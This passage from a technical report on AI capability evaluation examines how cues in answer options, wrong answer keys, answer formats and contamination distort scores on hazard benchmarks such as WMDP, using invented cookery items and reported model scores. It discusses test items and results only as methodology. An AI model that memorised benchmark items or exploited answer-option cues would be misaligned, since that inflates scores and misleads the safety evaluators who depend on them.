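Such a run would also help test another rival explanation. Filtering may have left the model less familiar with the language of biology as well as the facts, and a model may need that familiarity to use a cue. For example, it would struggle to pick the option that sounds most like a careful scientific statement if all four were full of words it had rarely seen.

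An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports this worry. They trained filtered models on documents that were deliberately wrong about biology, expecting WMDP scores to drop, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit heuristics in the test. Some of the 24 points might therefore come from the filtered models being worse at using cues. If so, the filtered models should have lower choices-only accuracy on the 405 questions than the unfiltered one, and training on the false documents should raise it again.

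They did rule out a simpler explanation, that the filtered models had seen too few multiple-choice questions. Extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, screened for hazardous biology, raised the robust score by about two points in both the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model, leaving a gap of nearly ten points between them. This test covered only the robust questions, so it does not show how unfamiliarity with the format might affect the models' use of cues on the other questions.

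### Keeping or discarding the flagged questions

Deleting every question that models can answer from the options alone is a poor default. It removes some valid questions, and it probably removes more of the easier ones, so a weak model's score on the rest falls towards chance. An evaluator can instead keep these questions, report their results separately, and look more closely at how models answer them.

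*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) asks three strong models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It flags a shortcut only if the models, by majority vote, can find the right option and the question they infer does not match the real one. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched and agreed with human annotators 82 percent of the time. Always answering "not flawed" would have produced 64 percent agreement.

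This is a better filter than choices-only success alone, but it makes mistakes in both directions. A model that picks the odd one out and then invents a fitting question will appear to have reasoned properly. The toolkit may also flag a sound item because a model recalled a true and relevant fact about an option but guessed the wrong question. For a hazard benchmark, a subject expert should read the flagged questions before anyone deletes them.

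Developers should also publish the choices-only score alongside the ordinary one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives WMDP chemistry scores from 58.6 to 78.2 percent and notes that all exceed the 25 percent expected from random choice. But models score 50 percent or more on the biology questions when given only the options, so 25 percent is too low a baseline, and chemistry needs its own choices-only run.

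For biology, we can roughly estimate how much the comparison matters. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Llama 4 Maverick a score of 86.4 percent with the questions shown. If the model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows 82 percent of the answers. The estimate drops to 72 percent if it instead gets 51 percent of the questions it doesn't know right, which is what Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in the same family, scored across the whole benchmark when shown only the options. This lower estimate assumes that Scout used no knowledge when it chose correctly from the options alone. Results from the filtered models give good reason to doubt that, so the true figure is probably somewhere between the two.

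Shortcuts on the 405 flagged questions can raise a very high score only slightly. A model that answers all of them correctly still needs 741 of the other 868 to reach 90 percent overall. Grok 4.6's reported 90.0 percent in biology therefore implies at least 85 percent on the robust questions, and shortcuts on the flagged third can add at most about five points to its score. How much of the 85 percent reflects knowledge depends on how many of the 868 robust questions a model that strong can answer from the options alone. The earlier results of 27 to 34 percent don't show this, because they come from weaker models, the same three that were used to choose the questions.

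## Finding and repairing options that give the answer away

A choices-only test measures how much the options reveal about the answer, but it doesn't identify which feature gives the answer away. To repair a question, an evaluator needs to know whether the correct option stands out by its length, grammar, subject or something else. A few lines of code can find some of these cues, but finding others takes a careful reader or a model that applies a reader's rules.

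### The common cues

Length is the cue with the most evidence behind it. Writers often have to add a condition or a reason to make the correct option true, while a wrong option can be brief. Suppose the question is why a cast-iron pan has rusted, and the options are "soap", "heat", "age" and "water left on bare metal where the coating has worn away". Someone who knows nothing about iron could pick the last option because it is the longest. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42 percent of WMDP's biology questions.

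Other cues are just as easy to illustrate:

- One option differs in kind. Among violin, cello, viola and trumpet, the trumpet stands out whatever the question was.
- Only one option fits the grammar. "A person who mends shoes is a" can end with "cobbler" but not with "upholsterer", "engraver" or "ironmonger".
- Wrong options use absolute words. "No cheese can be frozen" is false if there is a single exception, so a guesser prefers "some cheeses turn crumbly after freezing".
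- A distractor is impossible. One mathematics item with five options asks for a probability and offers 1.5. Ruling that out raises a guesser's chances from one in five to one in four.
- An option combines others, as in "both A and C". A test-taker who knows that A and C are true can choose it without considering B.
- The correct option repeats a distinctive word from the question.

A choices-only test misses the grammar and repetition cues, among others. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), a study of removing knowledge from models, gives an example of repetition. The text of one WMDP cybersecurity question includes a software setting whose name is an abbreviation of the correct answer.

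Options that combine other options, such as "all of the above" or "both A and B", cause two problems on WMDP. In the biology questions, they are correct most of the time, according to Farrell and colleagues, so choosing them on sight is a good strategy. Options like "both A and B" also refer to other options by letter, so if an evaluator shuffles the options without updating those letters, they will refer to the wrong statements and the answer key may become wrong.

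### Scoring a benchmark with simple rules

A rule-based baseline answers every question by a fixed rule and uses no model at all. *MovieQA* (2015), a benchmark of questions about films, called this kind of test-taker the "hasty student". Its rules included choosing the longest option, the shortest, the one whose length differed most from the rest, the one least like the others in meaning, and the one most similar to the question. To run such baselines on a hazard benchmark:

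1. Write down the rules before looking at the answer key, and decide whether to measure length in characters or words.
2. Apply each rule to every question. If two options tie, give half a mark when one of them is correct.
3. Compare each score with chance, allowing for the number of rules. The best of ten useless, unrelated rules would score about 28 percent on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions by luck.
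4. To combine rules, choose the combination on half of the questions and score it on the other half.

The length rule's 42 percent on WMDP's biology questions is far above what luck would explain, since random guessing would rarely score above about 27 percent. It is also slightly higher than the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' two filtered models when shown the questions. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, scored 44.0 percent when Farrell and colleagues tested it. These models may not have chosen by length, but we can't tell from their scores alone whether they know any biology.

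Farrell and colleagues guarded against lucky guesses by counting a question as known only if the model answered it correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. Gemma 2B met this standard on only 172 of the 1,273 questions. The test excludes correct answers that come from favoring a particular letter, but not those that come from favoring the longest option, which stays the longest in every order.

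The evidence for cybersecurity is much weaker. The *CIR* study looked at 28 WMDP questions. Retraining raised an unlearned model's accuracy on 21 of them, and the correct option was the longest in 11 of those 21 (52 percent), compared with one of the other seven (14 percent). Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven.

A low score from simple rules doesn't show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) applied simple rules to the text of six benchmarks of questions about videos, and the rules scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance. A Gemini model that saw the same text without the videos scored 10.8 points higher than the rules on average. Similarly, the models that answered WMDP's biology questions from the options alone scored 50 to 55 percent, so length alone can't explain their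 scores.

Models can also prefer long options when a benchmark's correct options are not longer. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested a vision-language model on 200 bird questions in which the wrong option was longer than the right one. The researchers read the model's internal states layer by layer and found that it began to favor the longer, wrong option in the middle layers, before it produced an answer. Such a preference raises scores on benchmarks where the correct options are longer and lowers them where the wrong options are longer.

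### Nineteen rules from education

Teachers have long used checklists to catch these faults before students see an exam. BenchMarker, the toolkit whose shortcut filter the previous section described, applies a 19-rule list that Marie Tarrant and colleagues used in 2006 to study nursing exams. Sorted by the main effect of breaking them, the rules are:

| Main effect of breaking the rule | Rules |
|---|---|
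| Gives the answer away | Keep options similar in length; make them fit the question's grammar; make distractors plausible; don't repeat the question's words in the correct option; avoid logical cues; avoid a correct option that gathers up elements of the others; avoid absolute terms |
| Makes the question harder to understand | Ask one focused question; state the whole problem in the question; use clear language; leave out irrelevant information; avoid negatives such as "except"; avoid blanks to fill in |
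| Makes the options harder to judge | Have a single best answer; avoid combined options; avoid "all of the above"; avoid "none of the above"; put numbers in order; avoid vague terms such as "often" |

BenchMarker checks each rule with a separate prompt containing a definition, three questions that break the rule and three that don't. Balepur and colleagues tried 23 models as judges and kept the one that agreed best with people on each rule. Across all the rules, the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 82 percent of 3,419 human labels on benchmark questions. Answering "not flawed" every time would have matched 74 percent. Cohen's kappa was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

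The judge did worse on 4,123 labels from university exams. It matched 86 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.33. Answering "not flawed" every time would have matched 93 percent, because so few of those questions broke a rule. Many of BenchMarker's flags on a carefully written benchmark will therefore be false alarms. Computer science researchers labelled the benchmark questions. They can judge whether options match in length, but it takes a virologist to judge whether a distractor about virology is plausible.

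The toolkit's audit covered up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. Education researchers consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules, and in seven of the benchmarks over 90 percent of questions seemed to do so. Questions taken from student exams had far fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or models. The five most common faults were unfocused questions, incompletely stated problems, unclear language, mismatched grammar and implausible distractors.

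Across ten models, average accuracy was 75 percent on questions with two or more writing errors and 83 percent on the rest. Accuracy was lower on the flawed questions in all 11 benchmarks that had both kinds. This makes sense because several of the most common errors confuse the test-taker without giving anything away. However, Balepur and colleagues didn't rewrite the questions for this comparison, so the flawed ones may also have been harder for other reasons. Dropping the flawed questions moved some models by two places in the ranking, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rising from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet falling from second to fourth. Dropping the questions flagged for shortcuts didn't change the ranking.

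All 12 are general benchmarks of science, mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge. None measures hazardous capabilities, so an evaluator can't assume that WMDP has the same faults at the same rates. The cues that Farrell and colleagues counted would raise WMDP scores, but unclear questions could be lowering them, and only an audit of the benchmark's wording would show by how much.

### Wrong answer keys

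When an answer key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer loses a mark. Piercy and colleagues had people relabel LVBench, a benchmark of questions about long videos, and corrected 20.5 percent of its keys. A model that always gave the true answer would have scored about 80 percent with the original keys.

High scores on WMDP suggest that its answer keys are better than that. If Grok 4.20 always chose the answer best supported by the evidence, its 91 percent score in biology would mean that a well-informed reader would disagree with at most 9 percent of the keys. The true share could be higher if the model remembers the published key or follows a cue to it, because its answer could then match a wrong key.

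One published WMDP item shows what an audit of the answer key should look for. It is about why natural epidemics are hard to tell from deliberate attacks in the historical record. Options A and C each describe a difficulty, D is "both A and C", and the key is A. A historian who thinks C is also true would choose D and be marked wrong.

An evaluator can find such items with little effort by listing the questions on which several strong models choose the same option but the answer key has a different one. Subject experts then answer these questions without seeing the key. The experts should also check a random sample of the remaining questions, because models that have memorised a wrong key will agree with it.

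### Repairs and what they break

When the correct option is the longest, the smallest repair is to lengthen a distractor. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of medical questions with images, has GPT-5.4 rewrite one or two distractors so that at least one ends up five characters longer than the correct option. The model must leave the question alone if no edit is safe, because extra words can make a wrong medical statement true.

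Applying this repair to every such question creates the opposite cue. If the correct option is never the longest of the four, a guesser can rule out the longest and be right a third of the time. The correct option should instead be the longest in about a quarter of four-option questions. For WMDP's biology set, that would mean extending a distractor in about 217 of the roughly 535 questions where the correct option is now the longest.

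When one option is the odd one out, the repair is to make the options alike in kind. Balepur and colleagues' study of reasoning models includes a question about demonstrating a reaction that releases heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. This is one question and one model, but the test is a good pattern to follow because it changed only the suspected cue. The repair can also make a question harder, since telling four similar things apart takes more knowledge.

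Having a model write new distractors is quicker but riskier. MMLU-Pro added model-written options to MMLU, and in the BenchMarker study, models averaged 63 percent accuracy on MMLU-Pro and 79 percent on MMLU. By the toolkit's count, implausible distractors rose from 7 to 17 percent, and "wrong" options that were actually correct rose from 10 to 22 percent. For example, the correct answer to one question is "zero", but a new distractor, that the quantity "does not change", is also correct. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from models being marked wrong for choosing a correct option.

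Models that write whole questions also tend to reproduce the length cue. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), most models that wrote questions from a passage made the correct option the longest in over half of their questions. When O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions, they tried to prevent this by telling it to keep answers similar in length and preferably not to make the correct one the longest. Questions written under such an instruction still need a rule-based check. When Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to fix the listed writing errors in TruthfulQA, the share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97 to 64 percent, but 56 percent of the rewritten questions had a new error.

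A fourth repair replaces an option with "none of the above". *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) did this to one randomly chosen option in each question and put the new option last. With four options, "none of the above" is correct a quarter of the time. Average accuracy for 18 open models on popular general benchmarks fell from 70.8 to 58.5 percent.

This method fails on questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers. If the best answer is removed, the second best becomes correct, so "none of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find these questions, about a fifth of MMLU, and left them unchanged. Removing option A would also break options such as "both A and C".

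The 12-point drop is hard to interpret. If every question had been altered, a model that never chose "none of the above" would lose about a quarter of its correct answers, or nearly 18 points for the average model. Reluctance to choose the new option could therefore explain much of the drop, and Elhady and colleagues cite research that found such reluctance in students. The method also doesn't remove the length cue. If the correct option is the longest in 42 percent of questions, and otherwise equally likely to be second, third or last in length, always choosing the longest option would still score about 36 percent after the change.

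Deleting questions avoids writing anything new, but it makes the test smaller. An evaluator would have to drop about 289 questions from WMDP's biology set, nearly a quarter of it, to bring the longest-option rule's score down to 25 percent by deletion alone, and the rest might cover the subject unevenly. O'Brien and colleagues deleted the questions that their choices-only filter had flagged, then scored seven small models, including their own unfiltered one, on the rest. Every model scored 7.8 to 10.2 points lower than on the full set, but the ranking stayed the same. This deletion therefore matters more when a developer compares a score with a fixed safety threshold than when they compare models with each other.

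### One item, repaired twice

Here is an invented question with most of the faults at once. When a cook whisks egg whites, a drop of yolk in the bowl causes an

- A. increase in whisking time, because fat from the yolk gets in the way of the proteins that hold the air
- B. louder whisk
- C. complete failure to foam under any conditions
- D. both B and C

Option A is correct. It is also the longest option, the only one that gives a reason and the only one that fits after "an". B is silly, C is worded in absolute terms, and D is wrong if either B or C is wrong. The evaluator first runs the longest-option rule and the choices-only test, both of which should select A. The evaluator then makes copies of the question, each with one cue removed, for example by shortening A or by changing "an" to "a or an". If accuracy falls on one copy, the model was probably using the cue removed from it.

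The first repair asks about a cause. Which liquid, if a cook adds a few drops to egg whites, will slow the foaming most?

- A. Lemon juice
- B. Sesame oil
- C. Cold water
- D. White vinegar

The options now match in grammar and are close in length, so the length rule no longer picks out the answer, B. Models may still choose it in a choices-only test, because oil is the only option that doesn't mix with water. If several models choose oil without seeing the question, and still choose it after the evaluator shuffles the options, the item needs another repair.

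The second repair moves the liquids into the question. Four bowls hold equal amounts of egg white. A cook adds a few drops of lemon juice to bowl 1, sesame oil to bowl 2 and cold water to bowl 3, adds nothing to bowl 4, and whisks them all the same way. Which bowl takes longest to foam? The options are bowl 1, bowl 2, bowl 3 and bowl 4.

In a choices-only test, these options don't hint at the answer. Over many items built like this, with the correct bowl varied at random, a model should score 25 percent, and a higher score would suggest that it remembers the items. But the oil still stands out once the model sees the question, and a choices-only test can't detect that. The evaluator needs a second question about the same bowls, such as which foam will hold up best if the cook whisks for too long. The answer is bowl 1, because acid makes the foam more stable. A model that knows about egg whites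 will switch from bowl 2 to bowl 1, while one that looks for the odd one out will pick the bowl with oil both times.

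## Asking the same questions without options

Removing the answer options removes every cue they provide, including cues that work only when a model sees the question and options together, whereas rewriting the options removes only the cues that an evaluator has noticed. Removing the options also changes the task, because producing an answer is harder than choosing one.

Suppose the question is which ingredient thickens custard made from powder, and the options are cornflour, sugar, vanilla and yellow colouring. Someone who has never made custard can pick cornflour by ruling out the other three. Without the options, they would have to know that cornflour is the thickener.

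A model answering a multiple-choice question only has to rank the right option above the wrong ones, but without options it has to find an acceptable answer among everything it could write. Chandak and colleagues compare idealised solvers to show why the second task is harder. A solver that can tell whether any single answer is right can also pass a multiple-choice test by checking each option. A solver that can only pick the best item from a list can't check single answers, because it relies on the list containing a right one.

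Models can also use the options to detect their own mistakes. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually first try to solve a multiple-choice question without using the options. If a model's answer isn't listed, it tries again or goes through the options one by one.

### Scoring each option separately

In the cloze format, the model never sees the options together. The evaluator gives it the question followed by one option, records how probable the model finds the words of that option, and repeats this for the others. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Because every extra word lowers the total probability, evaluators usually divide by length:

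score = (1/n) × [log p(w₁ | q) + log p(w₂ | q, w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

Here q is the question, w₁ to wₙ are the n tokens of the option, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given all the text before it. The logarithms are negative, so the chosen option is the one with the score closest to zero.

Take the question of why onions make cooks cry, and treat each word as one token. The probabilities are invented.

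| Option | Probability of each word | Sum of logs | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.91 |
| Their bright colour | 0.01, 0.2, 0.5 | −6.91 | −2.30 |
| Heat from the knife | 0.02, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | −6.73 | −1.68 |
| A gas released by cut cells | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 | −6.54 | −1.09 |

The model's answer is "dust" under the plain sum only because the word is short, and the division changes it to the gas, which is correct.

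The division can also overcorrect and favor long options, because their later words are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, as "by" is after "released", whatever the question was. This matters for WMDP, where O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, a little above Farrell and colleagues' figure. An evaluator can check for this by scoring each option again after a blank question. If the correct option still scores highest more than a quarter of the time, its wording is raising its score.

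Some multiple-choice questions can't be answered without seeing all the options, such as those that ask which option is the best or worst, or that have options like "both A and C". O'Brien and colleagues used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to identify such questions among WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. They excluded 197, leaving 1,076.

The table lists each model's cloze and multiple-choice scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained the first three models with and without text on hazardous biology, and the others are open models of similar size from other developers.

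| Model | Multiple choice, all 1,273 | Multiple choice, 868 "robust" | Cloze, 1,076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 33.87% | 26.77% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 34.68% | 24.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.60% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |

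Blind guessing on 1,076 questions would score between about 22.4 and 27.6 percent in 95 of 100 runs. Both filtered models score within that range on cloze, as do two more that O'Brien and colleagues trained with other combinations of the filters. All four score 34 to 37 percent on the robust multiple-choice questions, which is well above chance.

One explanation is that the filtered models know almost none of the material and get their remaining multiple-choice score from skill with the format. An attack on the models supports this. O'Brien and colleagues tuned changes to the models' internal states on 32 separate questions, then applied those changes while the models processed the prompt. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. Tuning on 32 questions can hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of others, and O'Brien and colleagues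 suspect that it brought out general heuristics for multiple-choice tests.

The other explanation is that cloze detects weak knowledge poorly. Even the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance, so a smaller amount of knowledge would be hard to detect. But that can't account for the whole result. On the robust questions, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. If it had done the same on cloze, the filtered models would have scored about 31 percent, but they scored 24 to 27. They may still have some knowledge that lets them recognise an answer without making its exact wording probable. The two columns also cover different questions, so the cleanest comparison would put the same questions to the same models in both formats.

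How the models compare depends a lot on the format. Gemma 3 4B beats the unfiltered model by eight points on the full multiple-choice test, but the two are level on cloze. Llama 3.1 leads on multiple choice, while Tulu 3 leads on cloze.

Cloze has a practical advantage for hazard benchmarks because the model has no opportunity to refuse. Its disadvantages are greater with current models. It gives no credit for a correct answer in different words. For example, a model that would have written "sulphur compounds" may assign a low probability to "a gas released by cut cells". It also doesn't let the model work anything out before answering, and it needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

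### Grading free answers against a reference

A model can instead answer in its own words, as it would for a user. In answer matching, the evaluator shows the model only the question, and a second model compares the first model's reply with a reference answer. For a question from a multiple-choice test, the reference is the correct option. The second model doesn't need knowledge of the subject, because it only checks whether the two answers mean the same thing.

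Chandak and colleagues tested how well this works on MATH, a set of mathematics problems that exists in both free-answer and multiple-choice versions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered the hardest problems. A rule-based program that checks whether mathematical expressions are equal supplied the true verdicts on its free answers. Chandak and colleagues then measured how closely each cheaper or more common method agreed with those verdicts, question by question, using Scott's π:

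π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Like Cohen's kappa, π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose a model's free answers are marked right on 50 of 100 questions, and its multiple-choice answers are marked right on 80, including all of those 50. The two methods agree on 70 questions. Across both methods, 65 percent of answers are marked right, so chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5 percent, and π is only 0.34.

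| Method | Agreement with the rule-based checker (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging answers without a reference | 0.72 |
| The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze | 0.07 |

On multiple choice, 85 percent of the disagreement came from questions that the model got right with options and wrong without them. The method of judging options separately had a π of only 0.43, even though it put the model's accuracy at about 50 percent, close to the roughly 52 percent from answer matching. The two methods gave the model credit for different questions, which an evaluator who compared only the totals would have missed.

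The 0.07 for cloze is a warning about the biology results, but perhaps a mild one, because hard mathematics problems need several steps of working, which cloze doesn't allow, whereas many WMDP biology questions ask for a fact. The unfiltered model's 36 percent shows that cloze detects some knowledge of those facts.

No rule-based checker exists for answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded replies from four large models by hand, about 800 on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult science questions). Recent models that matched each reply against the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even a model with 4 billion parameters came close. Strong models that judged the replies without a reference did worse, and over 80 percent of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. The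 human graders were not experts in every subject and also relied on the reference answers. The result therefore shows that a model can compare a reply with a reference answer as well as a careful person can, but a wrong reference answer would mislead both.

Removing the options changed which models looked best. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models on the questions that suited free answers. Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, and Llama 4 Scout fell in the GPQA-Diamond ranking. Several small commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest this is because developers tune commercial models for chat, which resembles free answering. Without options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points across the models, and the best reached about 60 percent.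 Removing the options can therefore reveal differences between leading models that score about the same on the multiple-choice version.

### Questions with several right answers and graders that make mistakes

Many multiple-choice questions need their options to show what kind of answer is wanted. "Which of these would best thicken a sauce?" can't be answered without its options, and rewording it as "What thickens a sauce?" allows many right answers. An evaluator could narrow the question by asking which maize starch is used to thicken sauces, but the reference answer would still have to include both "cornflour" and "cornstarch".

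Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had one correct answer, apart from differences in wording. That left 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and 493 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions they had graded, after an automatic filter had already removed more than half of MMLU-Pro. Questions in law, psychology and history were affected most. For WMDP's cloze subset, o3 had to judge whether a knowledgeable person could answer without the options, but not whether there was only one right answer. The 197 questions excluded from that subset are therefore probably only some of those that an evaluator would have to drop or rewrite for free answers. An evaluator who drops many questions should also score the multiple-choice version on the remaining ones, or part of the difference between formats will come from the change in questions.

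A model can also exploit the grader by listing several answers, such as flour, cornflour, arrowroot and potato starch, so that it includes the reference answer without committing to it. Chandak and colleagues did not test how well matching handles vague or multiple answers. They recommend also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that a high score on free answers alone would look suspicious. An evaluator can also require one final answer and tell the grader to reject lists.

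Honest grading errors have a predictable effect. Suppose the grader accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. A model with true accuracy s will then have a measured accuracy of

measured accuracy = s × t + (1 − s) × f, so s = (measured accuracy − f) / (t − f).

If t is 0.95 and f is 0.05, a measured accuracy of 40 percent corresponds to a true accuracy of about 39 percent. If the grader accepts 20 percent of wrong answers (f = 0.2), the true accuracy is about 27 percent. An evaluator can estimate t and f by having an expert grade a random sample of replies. For a hazard benchmark, that sample should include long, plausible answers, because a reply can use all the right terms and still get the mechanism wrong.

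### Open-ended tests in safety reports

Developers now use free-answer tests of biology alongside multiple choice. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes two in its biological and chemical evaluations. ProtocolQA Open-Ended is a free-response version of a test about laboratory protocols, and TroubleshootingBench is about finding out why an experiment failed. Tests like ProtocolQA, which exist both with and without options, are especially useful for checking how a model reaches its answers, because an evaluator can see which questions it answers only when the options are there.

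World-Class Biology, another free-answer test, has 96 questions about research scenarios. Experts wrote a reference explanation for each, with a rubric listing what a good answer must contain and which errors matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, in which the developer Reflection compares its Beam model with 12 other open models, reports a score of 37.9 percent for Beam. Kimi K3, the best of the 13, scored 47.9 percent. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that supplied the human figures, says 14 percent is above the average for biologists with doctorates.

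Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the 13 models under test, so each voted on its own answers. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that models favour their own replies in answer matching, but their graders compared short answers with a reference, which leaves less room for judgement than applying a rubric to a long explanation. An evaluator could check for this bias by leaving out each grader's vote on its own replies.

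Asking without options also brings back refusals, because a question about a pathogen then looks much like a request that a developer has trained the model to decline. Beam refused 4.9 percent of the World-Class Biology questions and answered 39.8 percent of the rest correctly. Using that figure for the whole test assumes that Beam would have done as well on the questions it refused. Its accuracy on the whole test would be about 38 percent if it knew none of the refused answers and 42.8 percent if it knew all of them, a range of about five points. The range is much wider for a model that refuses a third of the questions, so its score is weak evidence of what it knows.

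### Selecting every true statement

The multiple-response format still lists statements to choose from, but the number of correct ones isn't fixed at one. The test-taker gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. For example, a test-taker might have to pick which of several statements could explain why a loaf of bread came out dense.

- The yeast was old.
- The dough had too little time to rise.
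- The baker mixed the dough in a blue bowl.
- The baker sliced the loaf with a long knife.

A model must select the first two statements and nothing else. Selecting only the one about old yeast earns no credit, though it could have been the full answer to an ordinary multiple-choice question.

Someone who flips a coin for each of n statements gets all of them right with probability (1/2)ⁿ, which is 6.25 percent for four statements and about 0.1 percent for ten. More generally, a test-taker who judges each statement correctly with probability r, independently of the others, gets full credit with probability rⁿ.

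| Accuracy on each statement | Full credit, 4 statements | Full credit, 10 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 3% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |

Cues in the wording therefore help much less than in ordinary multiple choice. A model that could judge 70 percent of statements correctly from their wording alone would still fail almost every question with ten statements.

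The Virology Capabilities Test uses this format for questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology, with four to ten statements each. Reflection used 107 of the 279 questions, those that don't need images, and applied the same scoring rule to two related tests, on molecular biology and on work with human pathogens. The table gives the results, with World-Class Biology for comparison.

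| Test | Format | Questions | Human reference | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple response | 107 | 21.1% (experts' score) | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Multiple response | 100 | 31% (above the median expert) | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Multiple response | 200 | 33% (above the median expert) | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | Free answer | 96 | 14% (above the mean for PhD-level biologists) | 37.9% |

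Beam's virology score is about two and a half times the experts' score, but the scoring rule magnifies the difference. If every question had seven statements and each judgement were independent, Beam would judge about 91 percent of individual statements correctly and the experts about 80 percent.

The order of the leading models is also uncertain. On 107 questions, a score of 52 percent has a margin of error of more than nine points. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4 percent and Kimi K3 scored 50.5 percent, so a different set of virology questions could easily have reversed their order.

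A model can score low in this format for reasons other than ignorance. Reflection marked refusals as wrong on all three multiple-response tests and did not count them separately. Its testing software asked models to reply with "ANSWER: $LETTERS", with "$LETTERS" standing for the letters of the statements they chose. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software treated their answers as missing until Reflection began removing the sign before reading the replies. A fault like this can make a capable model look safe, so an evaluator should read some of the replies that scored zero.

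The format doesn't remove every cue, since a statement containing "never" is still more likely to be false. An evaluator can run the choices-only test here too, but coin-flipping is too low a baseline if the number of true statements is predictable. A guesser who knows that two of four statements are always true will judge all four correctly one time in six, compared with one time in 16 for coin-flipping.

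Evaluators should also publish accuracy on individual statements beside the score for full credit. Chandak and colleagues argue that formats with several correct options make a model judge each one separately, which is harder than picking the best from a list. This limits lucky guesses, but the format gives no credit for partial knowledge. A model that finds two of the three reasons why an experiment failed scores zero, yet it could still considerably help the person running the experiment.

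## Checking whether the model has seen the test

Even with the answer options removed, a model may be able to write out the reference answer from memory if the question and answer were in its training data. On a hazard benchmark, the evaluator has to distinguish memory of a test item from memory of hazardous facts, since only the second is part of what the benchmark measures.

Suppose a cookery test asks how hot sugar syrup must get to reach the soft-ball stage, and the answer is about 115°C. One model learned this from recipes, while another saw the test question with its answer. Both answer correctly, but the evaluator is using the test to sample a much larger subject. The first model probably also learned the temperature for toffee, but the second may know nothing else about sugar, so its score overstates its knowledge of cookery.

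The two kinds of memory overlap, since a question printed with its answer also teaches the fact. A model that learned a hazardous fact from a leaked question could still pass it on. Contamination therefore undermines the total score, which is supposed to represent the whole subject, more than it undermines the interpretation of any one answer.

Test items can leak in several forms:

- An exact copy has the question and answer word for word, usually because someone reposted the benchmark's files.
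- A paraphrase asks the same thing in other words, for example on a flashcard or in a translation. A search for matching text will miss it.
- A leaked answer key may list only letters. It helps a model that can connect each letter to its question, and it stops helping once the evaluator shuffles the options.
- A public write-up explains how someone solved a cybersecurity challenge.

Write-ups are the hardest of these to classify because a model can learn a cybersecurity technique from them or just memorize the answer. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, or examines files, to find a secret string called the flag. Competitors often publish write-ups of their solutions afterwards, sometimes with the flag included. An evaluator can check whether a model has only memorized the flag by replacing it and seeing whether the model submits the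 old one or finds the new one. To check whether the model can apply the technique to other systems, the evaluator has to change the vulnerability as well.

### Dates, web searches and planted strings

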